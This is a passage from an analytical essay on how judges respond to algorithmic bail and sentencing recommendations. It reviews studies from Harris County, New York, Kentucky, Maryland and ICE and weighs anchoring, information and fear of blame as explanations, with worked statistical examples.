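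Disagreeing also takes more effort with some systems than with others. In Dane County, the commissioner could depart from the non-binding recommendation by announcing a different bond at the end of a three-to-seven-minute hearing. A judge in Rio de Janeiro who rejects a draft from ASSIS has to write another judgment.

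## The view that following the suggestion improves decisions

Following a suggested outcome does harm only if that outcome is worse than the one the judge would have chosen alone. Suppose a judge is about to jail a man who would have returned to court, but releases him after seeing that the software rates him a low risk. The man spends the months before his trial at home, and the public loses nothing. It hardly matters to him whether the judge anchored on the recommendation, feared a supervisor or was really persuaded.

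Supporters of the software think such cases are common, because judges working alone disagree with one another and respond to things that have nothing to do with the defendant. They see most of the overrides that sceptics welcome as missed chances for a better decision.

### How far judges disagree

Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, hold tens of thousands of bail hearings a year. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* examines 22,361 cases that 21 of these magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. In each case, the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and a secured bond, which requires money.

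The researchers compared each case with a similar one before the same magistrate and a similar one before a colleague, giving most weight to facts such as the charge and the defendant's age. Magistrates' decisions matched their own in similar cases 76% of the time, but matched their colleagues' only about 55% of the time.

Colleagues agreed only 55% of the time. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so two magistrates who each refused that share at random would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71). The lower observed rate suggests that some magistrates grant these bonds far more often than others, although it may also reflect how the researchers sampled the pairs.

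For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short series of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts reproduced at least 85% of decisions, after the researchers excluded cases that no simple rule could explain. But the rules varied between magistrates. Models of two magistrates' habits gave opposite answers in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or under. For 12 of the 21, whether the defendant was African American was among the 15 most useful facts for predicting the decision.

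If two cases are alike and have one right answer, opposite decisions mean at least one magistrate was wrong. Disagreement in 45% of pairs would then mean that at least 22.5% of the decisions were wrong.

However, cases that look the same in a database may differ in important ways. The researchers read the records of 100 of the decisions they had set aside, and every one involved a mistake on a form, information from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data. Two defendants had the same entry, misdemeanour assault on a family member. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, while the other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The magistrate gave a personal bond only to the first, but software working from that database would have had no basis for distinguishing them.

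The researchers also had no data on what defendants did after release. They could show that magistrates differed, but not which magistrates were right.

### New York and the missing outcomes

The best-known attempt to find out whether software would do better used bail cases from New York City. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning program to predict defendants' behaviour and simulated what would have happened if it had decided whom to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Racial disparities fell as well. ("Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the risk that New York law told judges to consider.)

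Such simulations face the *selective labels problem*. A program learns from past cases labelled with what the defendant went on to do, but those labels exist only for defendants whom a judge released. A judge may also have jailed a man for a reason missing from the data, such as a remark that he planned to leave the state. The program would then rate him as safe based only on his short criminal record.

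Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of this problem by using New York's roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the program choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail as well. The remaining 80 were all actually released, so the researchers know how many missed court. If nine of them did, compared with 12 of the 80 the strict judge released, the program chose better than the strict judge. Without random assignment, the lenient judge might have received safer defendants.

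This comparison works only when the program is stricter than the judge. It cannot test decisions to free people whom the judge jailed, and the simulations with the largest gains include many of these. The researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of released people with similar records. They checked how much the results depended on this estimate, but it would be too optimistic if judges had often noticed real dangers that were not in the records.

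The simulation also assumes that the court always follows the program's advice, so its figures are closer to an upper limit on what advice could achieve. In Dane County, where the commissioner was free to ignore a much simpler tool, errors did not measurably fall.

Judges might also have aims that the program ignores, such as avoiding violent crime in particular. Kleinberg and colleagues found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, which partly answers this objection. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, tests whether judges' aims or private knowledge could explain their decisions. It estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting how defendants would behave. This is a minimum, because the test counts judges as mistaken only when their aims or private knowledge could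 not explain their decisions, but it does not show that most judges predict badly.

### What happens when judges override

The New York simulations compare decisions judges made without the program to those the program would have made alone. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied whether judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation made better decisions when they overrode it.

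The judges worked in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In the 2023 working paper, which has the same main result as the published article, Angelova and colleagues analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime from 1 to 6. It recommended detention only for defendants who scored 6 for new crime, about 16% of the total. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

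A judge may override the tool simply because she wants to release more people than its designers did. That is a difference in values and does not show that she predicts better or worse. To remove it, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

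Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again, and the rate counts only people who were released. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them (17.5%) commit misconduct. If the 80 defendants with the lowest scores had been released instead, 12 of them (15%) would have. The judge's discretion therefore raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who released a different number of people, but still released those with the lowest scores first, would have an effect of zero.

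The algorithm's 80 would include some people whom the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem applies here too. Angelova and colleagues again relied on the nearly random assignment of judges. Among defendants below a given score, some judges released almost everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, fitted a line, and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate how often the whole group would have misbehaved if everyone had been released. For all defendants in the city, the estimate was 14.7%.

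About 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 300 incidents a year. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing defendants at random, although the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly all. The 90% estimate is firmer and changed little when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

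The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if everyone had been released. The judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer, on average, than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, about 14.7 per 100 defendants instead of 13.2, because more people would have been free.

The remaining 10%, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. The differences between judges do not seem to be due to luck, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well. The better judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally than the algorithm did.

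### What the better judges knew

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify those six with confidence. Angelova and colleagues instead formed one group of judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and put everyone else in a second group. The second group therefore probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, had similar years of experience, and used the facts in the algorithm, such as criminal record and probation status, in nearly the same way. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but no other personal characteristic the researchers checked made a clear difference.

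The groups differed in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were much less likely to release someone who had an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whom court staff had flagged as a possible danger, and these facts did predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones put more weight on race, and the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

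The researchers also examined judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge had usually not been the one who released that person, and the next defendants had no connection with the crime. Yet over the following four shifts, the judges' release rate fell by 5.4 percentage points. It fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. By the fourth shift, release rates had returned to normal. The judges reacted this way even with a recommendation in front of them, which strongly supports the claim that unaided judgment responds to irrelevant events.

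Angelova and colleagues call their explanation of the difference between the groups suggestive. The better judges were more likely to order drug treatment or supervision, while the weaker ones were more likely to require monetary bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' success may come from those orders rather than from their choice of whom to release.

If a court required all 62 judges to follow the algorithm, there would probably be less misconduct overall, but the court would lose the benefit of the best judges' overrides. To let only those judges override the algorithm, the court would first need to identify them, and even 37,855 cases were not enough to do that reliably.

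These judges also had little evidence to weigh. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, without having spoken to the defendant or either lawyer. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The study shows that most of these judges were worse than a scoring formula at assessing a written report, but it is weak evidence about how a judge would compare with a formula after hearing two days of testimony.

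### Where no later event shows who was right

The argument for following the software is strongest at bail because defendants' later behaviour shows whether a prediction was right. Even there, the tools are only moderately accurate. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six American pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the *area under the curve*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to offend or miss court has a higher risk score than one who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the research comparing algorithms with people as mixed, so the result from the mid-Atlantic city may not hold elsewhere.

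Bail law in that city gave judges a single aim, to release most defendants while keeping misconduct low. Sentencing judges have several aims. The Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants would have counted as a mistake if judged only by later crimes, even if it served another aim. Angelova and colleagues say that multiple aims make it hard to measure what discretion adds at sentencing.

Trials are even harder to assess, because researchers usually have no independent record of what happened. Software trained on old verdicts could learn only what courts tend to decide. In the hypothetical assault trial with the neighbour and the brother, it might correctly predict that eight in ten judges would convict even if the brother were telling the truth.

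The same is true of a suggested sentence. At best, the program in Kota Kinabalu could show the magistrate what other magistrates had done. Following it would help courts treat similar defendants alike, but the usual sentence might itself be too harsh.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

A standard formula in statistics separates the two kinds of error:

average squared error = bias² + variance

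Bias is the distance between the average decision and the right one, and variance measures how widely decisions scatter around their average. Suppose the right sentence for a theft is six months, and ten judges working alone would impose 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 months. Their average is six months, so the bias is 0, but the variance is 3.

If the software suggests seven months and all ten judges follow it, every sentence is one month too long. The variance disappears, and the one-month bias leaves an average squared error of 1, down from 3. If the software suggests nine months, the error rises to 9, three times the error without software. In this example, following the software reduces the error as long as its suggestion is less than about 1.7 months from the right sentence.

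A court can observe the variance in sentences but not their bias, because nobody has a list of correct sentences. Officials who introduced the software would see ten different sentences become one whether or not the suggested sentence was biased, and might report success either way.

The formula also does not account for who suffers from the error. With ten independent judges, an excessive sentence depends partly on which judge hears the case, whereas a mistake in the software affects the same kind of person every time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention research showing that a tool that treats women like men can overstate women's risk of reoffending. A woman whose risk was overstated would face the same error before every judge who used the tool, and again if the police arrested her a second time.

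Appeals may also be less likely to correct a mistake that all judges share. If one judge imposes nine months where others impose six, the defence can point to the lighter sentences. If every court imposes nine, the defence has no lighter sentences to cite, and the next version of the software will be trained on data in which nine months is the norm.

Defenders of the software reply that human errors are not random either. The judges who became stricter after an unrelated violent crime did so mainly toward non-white defendants. In Harris County, magistrates could reach opposite decisions based on a defendant's age, but each magistrate would probably treat young defendants consistently. Appeals do not reliably correct these patterns, because higher courts usually defer to the judge who heard the case.

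*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* adds that a simple, public formula is easier to examine and correct than a person. Researchers can run it on thousands of cases, including invented ones that differ only in the defendant's sex, but they cannot ask a magistrate to decide that many. If they find that a tool exaggerates women's risk, its owners can correct it for every court at once.

This is a good reply when the formula is public and its mistakes can be found later, for example by counting how many of the women reoffended. It is much weaker if a program leads judges to disbelieve a certain kind of witness.

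## Why judges follow a recommendation: anchoring, information or blame

A judge who intends to impose six months but imposes eight after seeing a suggestion of nine may have anchored on the number. The judge may also have learned from the suggestion that other courts usually punish the offence more heavily, or may have wanted a sentence that would be easier to defend if the case later caused a scandal. The sentence is eight months in each case, so the reason cannot be inferred from it alone. The reason matters because a court would want to prevent anchoring but may have bought the software to inform its judges.

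In the Dane County trial, the commissioner disagreed with the tool nearly one-fifth less often when shown its printout. The trial measured this shift well but was not designed to explain it.

### Random, redundant and wrong suggestions

Researchers can separate these causes by varying how informative the suggestion is. It can be random, as when the judge watches someone draw it from a hat, redundant because it only restates what the judge already knows, or known to be wrong, as when the judge can see that a clerk entered the wrong offence.

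| Cause | Random suggestion | Redundant suggestion | Suggestion known to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The decision moves toward it | The decision moves toward it | The decision moves toward it |
| Information | No change | No change | No change, unless the error itself reveals something |
| Blame | No change, if critics would also know it was random | The decision moves toward it | Little change, if the judge could prove the error |

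In the German dice experiments, lawyers moved toward a random suggestion, so anchoring can occur without the other two causes. This doesn't show that anchoring is the main cause in court, where a suggestion usually also carries some information and official authority. The other two columns are therefore more useful for studying real software, and most of the evidence from real decisions concerns suggestions that were redundant or mistaken.

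### How much a judge should learn

A judge who cares only about accuracy should still move toward a good tool. To say how far, we need a standard of accuracy. Here, an error is the distance between an estimate and the sentence the judge would choose with unlimited time and complete information. Suppose that neither the judge nor the tool is too harsh or too lenient on average, and that the judge combines the two estimates:

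final sentence = (1 − w) × judge's estimate + w × tool's estimate

The weight w is the judge's weight of advice. A standard result in statistics gives the value of w that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

w = (s_j² − r·s_j·s_t) / (s_j² + s_t² − 2r·s_j·s_t)

In this formula, s_j and s_t are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the judge's and the tool's errors. The correlation r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

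Suppose the judge's errors are typically 6 months and the tool's are 9. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight to give the tool's suggestion is 36 / (36 + 81), or about 0.31. A judge who favours 6 months and sees a suggestion of 9 should then settle on about 6.9. The suggestion should get this weight even though the tool is less accurate than the judge, because the tool's errors will sometimes cancel the judge's.

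The benefit shrinks as the errors become more alike:

| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight for the tool | Typical error after combining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 5.0 months |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 5.7 months |
| 2/3 | 0 | 6.0 months |

At a correlation of two-thirds, the numerator is 36 − 36, so the best weight on the tool's suggestion is zero. At higher correlations, the best weight is negative. If the tool makes the same mistakes as the judge but larger, a suggestion above the judge's own figure is a sign that both are too high.

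This is a problem for software that works from the same file as the judge. If a police report overstates the value of stolen goods, the judge and the program will both tend to choose too long a sentence. Their agreement may reassure the judge, but it is weak evidence that either is right. A program that drafts judgments from the case file could therefore deserve little weight even if its drafts were nearly as good as the judge's own. Software that retrieves unfamiliar cases from other courts is more likely to give the judge new information, although it may have misread the file when it chose them.

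The answer changes if the tool is more accurate than the judge. If the error sizes are swapped, so that the judge's is 9 months and the tool's is 6, a correlation of two-thirds between their errors gives the suggestion a weight of 1, and the judge should adopt it. Supporters of bail algorithms think many judges are in roughly this position.

The size of a shift is therefore weak evidence of its cause. In the anchoring experiments, answers moved by a third to a half of the distance between the anchors. A shift of a third would be an error if the anchor came from dice, but close to ideal if it came from a tool with independent errors, like the one described above.

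### New advice from old scores in Kentucky

Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 comes closest to testing whether a recommendation affects judges when it gives them no new information, because it added advice to a risk assessment they could already see. Albright studied the reform using about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013.

A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, would telephone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival at the jail. The officer described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge set bail within a few minutes. The officer could also report a risk level, which came from a points score based on twelve yes-or-no questions. Judges were not told the score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reproduces the scoring table. A pending case added 7 points, while an earlier failure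 to appear, a misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the highest score in the moderate group, and one who also had no verified means of support had 14 and was classed as high risk.

The reform gave no advice about high-risk defendants, but judges would have had to change their decisions a lot to follow its advice to release everyone else without money bail. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. According to Albright, a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing.

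Albright first compared how decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, a design known as *difference-in-differences*. The change for high-risk defendants shows what would probably have happened to the others without the advice. Relative to that change, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for the low- and moderate-risk group, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%. The rise was between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. Albright found no sign that the groups were already moving apart before the reform, although the data cover less than three months of that period.

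Defendants with 2 points and defendants with 20 differ in many ways, so Albright also compared those on either side of the cut-off. After the reform, judges released defendants just below it without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often than those just above it. Besides the advice, this gap also arose because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high" for defendants just below the cut-off, and because those just above it were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one, a design called *difference-in-discontinuities*, leaves an effect of 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% rate of release without money bail among defendants with 14 points.

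Since the reform also made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already been using it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it. If judges respond to the label the same way whenever they hear it, they had been using it in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% reduces the estimated effect of the advice to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is still an increase of 30–40% for these marginal cases.

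Albright also looked at people accused only of misdemeanours who scored zero. They had no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates, so judges could have learned almost nothing new from the risk level. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, which makes this the most persuasive result in the study.

Judges could depart from the advice by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", and many did. A 15-point rise from 31% in the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail would still leave more than half with money bail or in detention. The advice therefore had a large effect on judges even though they often rejected it.

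### Albright's explanation

Albright argues that the reform made leniency less risky for judges. The public can see a judge's mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but not if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to be harsh.

In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × cost of blame for it > chance that bail leads to detention × cost of detaining someone

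For example, suppose money bail has a 50% chance of keeping a defendant in jail, and the judge puts the cost of detaining someone at 4. The right-hand side is then 2. If the defendant has a 15% chance of misconduct and the cost of blame is 20, the left-hand side is 3, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, and the judge expects critics to blame the legislature for part of any mistake. If the cost of blame falls to 12, the left-hand side becomes 1.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 15%.

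If advice mattered only because it conveyed a prediction, the reform should have changed nothing, since judges already had the risk levels. If advice also reduced the consequences judges face for mistakes, leniency should have increased for the low- and moderate-risk groups and stayed the same for the high-risk group. The results match the second prediction. As Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

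The direct evidence that judges think this way is anecdotal. Albright cites reports that New York judges, after a bail reform, routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man who had received low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment. These cases make the explanation plausible, but neither involved a Kentucky judge.

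### What the Kentucky study rules out

The study shows that something other than a new risk prediction influenced judges, but this could have been either blame or anchoring, since both would produce the same pattern. Before June 2011, a judge who heard that a defendant's risk was "moderate" had no suggested outcome to start from. Afterwards, the judge also heard "release without money bail", and may have looked for reasons to reject it instead of deciding afresh. High-risk cases had no such starting point, so anchoring, like blame, predicts no change there.

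Judges may also have thought they owed some respect to the legislature, which is entitled to decide how much risk the public should accept. A judge who became more lenient for this reason would have learned something about policy but nothing about the defendant. Neither side of Albright's comparison includes this kind of information.

Even information about risk is hard to rule out completely as an explanation. A "moderate" rating meant that a defendant was riskier than someone in the low group, but it didn't give the probability that either would miss court. A judge who had assumed that moderate meant a one-in-three chance might have concluded from the new advice that the real figure was lower. Such an inference is much less likely for the misdemeanour defendants with no record.

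Those defendants, however, are slightly harder for the blame explanation to account for. In the example above, the advice reduced the blame for misconduct by 8. That lowers the expected blame for releasing someone with a 15% chance of misconduct by 1.2, but only by 0.24 if the chance is 3%. This would suggest a smaller response where the risk was obviously low, but the rise was about as large as in the whole sample. Many judges may already have been close to changing their minds about these defendants, in which case even a small reduction would have been enough.

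Albright's descriptions of the result vary. An abstract from November 2024 refers to "reputational cover", and the April 2025 version to reduced liability. The summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website says only that the results are consistent with recommendations changing "the cost of certain decisions". This broader wording fits the evidence better, since a decision might have drawbacks for a judge that are unrelated to public criticism.

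### The cost of being wrong against advice

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) sets out a more general model, in which a recommendation can change both the judge's estimate of the risk (the information effect) and how much risk the judge will accept.

If c₁ is the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved and c₂ the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend, a judge with no recommendation should release anyone whose risk is at or below this threshold:

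threshold = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If the judge's penalty is 1 for jailing someone who would not offend and 4 for releasing someone who does, the risk threshold for jail is 1/5, or 20%. McLaughlin and Spiess add an extra penalty for mistakes the judge makes against advice. Suppose the tool recommends jail, which adds 5 to the penalty for releasing someone who offends. The threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 4 + 5), or 10%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 15% would release the defendant without the recommendation and jail them with it, even if the recommendation had no effect on the judge's estimate.

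In such a case, the judge may have noticed something reassuring about the defendant that the software could not take into account, but not acted on it. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this can make a recommendation worse than none if the judge has much more information than the tool and is afraid enough of departing from the recommendation.

Their model also predicts that advice will not have this effect on a judge who is certain that a defendant will behave, because that judge has no mistake to fear and can ignore a recommendation to jail. The effect should be largest in doubtful cases. The Allegheny County call workers more often rejected scores that a technical fault had made wrong, which is compatible with this prediction, though they may just have trusted those scores less.

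The prediction changes if departing from advice burdens the judge even when the judge turns out to be right, for example by requiring the written explanation or supervisor's approval emphasised in the conformity view. McLaughlin and Spiess show that such a burden can make a judge follow advice the judge knows is wrong. With the values above, a judge who faced a burden of more than 1 for every departure would follow advice to jail even a defendant who was certain to behave. A suggestion that everybody knows is wrong could therefore help distinguish fear of blame from a wish to avoid extra work.

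However, it cannot distinguish blame from *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same equations from loss aversion. If a judge treats the recommended outcome as the normal one, doing worse than the recommendation feels like a loss. A judge who gave losses twice the weight of gains would behave exactly as if every mistake against advice carried twice the penalty, even if nobody else ever learned of the decision.

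Loss aversion differs from the anchoring in the dice experiments, but it also depends on the suggestion becoming a reference point for the judge. Researchers cannot distinguish loss aversion from fear of criticism using only a list of decisions and recommendations. They would also have to vary whether anyone could criticise the judge.

The blame version of this model fits Kentucky less well than Albright's does. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that judges face an added penalty for mistakes made against advice. In Kentucky the advice was to release, so a judge would incur that penalty by jailing someone who would have behaved. That mistake, as they point out, is usually invisible, so fear of being caught making it can hardly explain a 15-point rise in leniency. Albright instead assumes that judges who follow the advice receive less blame for a visible mistake. The two models predict different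 responses to harsh advice, because an added penalty should make judges especially reluctant to be more lenient than the tool.

### Miscalculated guidelines in Maryland

Errors in official sentencing recommendations offer some evidence on this point. In *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied Maryland's circuit court, where court staff and lawyers use a worksheet to calculate an advisory sentence. They identified cases in which the recommendation did not match the facts, apparently by mistake. Such an error adds no information about the crime or the defendant. If sentences follow the wrong recommendation anyway, it must have influenced them, because the match cannot be due only to judges and guidelines agreeing about how serious a crime is.

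In violent cases, judges tended to follow sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly low but appeared to discount those that were mistakenly high. Bushway and colleagues did not find this asymmetry for property and drug offences, which are simpler and more common.

Anchoring alone does not easily explain the asymmetry, because a high number should influence judges as strongly as a low one. Fear of departing from a harsh recommendation does not explain it either, since the judges in violent cases seem to have been fairly willing to depart from one. Albright's idea fits the pattern better, because leniency toward a violent offender is the kind of decision most likely to bring a judge public criticism, and a low official figure offers some protection. But judges who thought the guidelines too harsh might also have accepted errors that lowered the recommendation and corrected those that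 raised it.

Judges may also follow a recommendation because they treat it as information. A judge who does not know that the recommendation was miscalculated has good reason to give it weight. Researchers can therefore use the Maryland errors to study how judges respond to wrong recommendations, but to study how judges respond to recommendations they know are wrong, they would need to know which errors the judges had noticed.

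The errors had little effect on how long people stayed in prison, because parole boards counteracted most of the guidelines' remaining influence.

### When a tool stops recommending release

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people facing deportation, uses a software tool that could originally recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release, a change opposite in this respect to the Kentucky reform. It also cut referrals by two-thirds, so the tool began recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

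*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the change and found that release decisions fell by about half, from roughly 10% of cases to 5%. Officers overrode recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule an officer who ordered release.

This is difficult to explain as accurate learning. A tool that recommends detention for almost everybody provides little information about any one person, so an officer who understood the change should have given its advice less weight. But the officers may not have understood it, because the agency did not make the change openly. Hausman concludes that they barely adjusted how much they relied on the tool.

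Before the change, officers had rejected more than half of the recommendations to release but almost none of the recommendations to detain. Equal anchoring in both directions would not by itself produce this difference. Fear of blame might, since an officer who releases someone against advice could be blamed if that person disappears. But officers may also have favoured detention from the start, or thought their superiors did.

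Hausman's evidence on the effect of advice alone is weaker than Albright's, because ICE changed the tool's flight-risk scores at the same time and the effects of the two changes cannot be separated. ICE officers are also not judges. They answer to supervisors who can reverse them, and Hausman suggests this lack of independence is one reason they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain.

### An experiment to separate the causes

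To separate the three causes, an experiment would need to vary both the source of the advice and the judge's exposure to criticism. Several hundred judges could decide the same set of old bail cases. Each file would include the defendant's risk score and a recommendation, either "release" or "money bail". Researchers would measure how much more often judges release a defendant when the recommendation is "release".

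Researchers would assign each judge at random to one of four groups.

| Source of the recommendation | Will colleagues review the decision? | Hypothetical rise in release when advised |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss that the judge watches | No | 4 points |
| A cut-off applied to the score in the file | No | 4 points |
| A cut-off applied to the score in the file | Yes | 9 points |
| A tool with information that is not in the file | No | 12 points |

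The coin toss measures anchoring, since its result gives the judge no information and nobody else will see it. In the groups with a cut-off, researchers would give some judges a strict one and others a lenient one. The same defendant would then receive opposite recommendations based on the same score, which every judge could already see. If these recommendations had a larger effect than the coin toss, judges would be responding to something besides the number or word in front of them, such as the rule's apparent authority.

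In the third group, colleagues who can see the recommendation would question judges about any defendant who later missed court or committed a crime. In the hypothetical results, this review raises the effect from 4 points to 9, so fear of blame accounts for 5. The fourth group needs a different method, because a genuine tool cannot give opposite advice on the same facts. Researchers could use cases in which two genuine tools disagree and show each judge only one recommendation. If the effect were 12 points, learning would account for about 8, assuming that anchoring is as strong as with the coin toss. Researchers could also include a recommendation with an obvious clerical error in some files, to see whether judges follow advice they know is wrong.

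Giving every judge some cases of each kind would be cheaper but could mislead, because a judge's response to one recommendation may depend on the others the judge has seen, as Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. A judge who often sees a tool make mistakes may stop trusting it, and one who sees it only occasionally may ignore it for the sake of consistency. The Dane County trial, in which the printout appeared in half the cases on average, could have had the second problem. In the proposed experiment, a judge who had just watched ten coin tosses might dismiss a useful recommendation in the eleventh case. Raji and Liu therefore treat the judge's whole sequence of cases as part of the experiment, which is why each judge here would stay in one group.

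Judges also probably fear a review by colleagues much less than a newspaper story or a lost election, so this experiment would probably underestimate the effect of blame. A court that already uses a recommendation tool could test that effect more realistically. It could show the advice to all its judges, but tell only a randomly chosen half that it would publish the advice whenever a released defendant was arrested again. Those judges could expect more criticism for releasing someone against the tool's advice and less for releasing someone on its advice. If blame matters, they should follow the recommendations more closely than their colleagues do.

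## Whether judges weigh the evidence differently

The experiment just described would help explain why judges follow a recommendation, but it would record only their decisions. A judge who weighs the evidence may reach the same decision as one who only checks the suggested outcome.

A changed outcome is ambiguous too. In the hypothetical assault trial with the neighbour and the brother, a judge about to acquit might see a proposed conviction, go back to the phone records, realise she had misread them, and convict. The software would have changed her decision by making her weigh the evidence more carefully.

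### Changing the evidence instead of the suggestion

Researchers can test whether judges weigh the evidence by changing it and seeing whether their decisions change. Suppose half of a large group of judges receive the assault file, and the other half receive the same file plus a report that the street lamp outside the neighbour's house was broken that night. Judges who weigh the evidence should convict less often when they have the report. The researchers then repeat the comparison with judges who also receive a draft conviction, written before the report arrived. The table gives hypothetical conviction rates, including two ways the draft might affect them.

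| | Without lamp report | With lamp report | Average | Effect of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Draft shifts the outcome only | 80% | 50% | 65% | 30 points |
| Draft displaces the assessment only | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |

In the second row, the draft leads to more convictions, but the report matters as much as before. In the third, the average conviction rate has not moved, although judges now respond much less to the report:

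share of the response lost = 1 − (effect of the report with a draft / effect without one) = 1 − 10/30 = 0.67

Other measures, such as time spent, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If judges read on a screen, software can record how long they spend on each page. A judge who spends two minutes on statements that take 20 minutes to read has probably not weighed them. But a judge may also finish a case sooner because the decision-support software saved some typing.

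Researchers can also ask judges afterwards which facts they remember. If judges who were given a draft recall the neighbour's identification but not the broken lamp, the draft may have narrowed their reading. However, judges can remember a fact without using it. In one German experiment, participants could tell strong defence arguments from weak ones, but the sentences they gave did not reflect the difference.

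The order in which judges reason is harder to observe. Luo reports that Chinese judges start from the recommended outcome and work backwards, but this finding relies on judges' later descriptions. In a *think-aloud* study, judges voice their thoughts as they decide. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) used this method to study how judges respond to explanations of the Public Safety Assessment, with cases based on 500 real defendants from a county in Iowa. Each set of cases included two defendants who were identical except for name and race, to check whether judges reasoned about them in the same way. Having to speak may make judges reason in a more orderly way than usual.

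When people decide in groups, researchers can record what they say without giving them an extra task. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and took note of extreme ones. Most trial judges decide alone, so a similar study in court would probably have to use panels of judges.

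### How a score changes the weight given to risk

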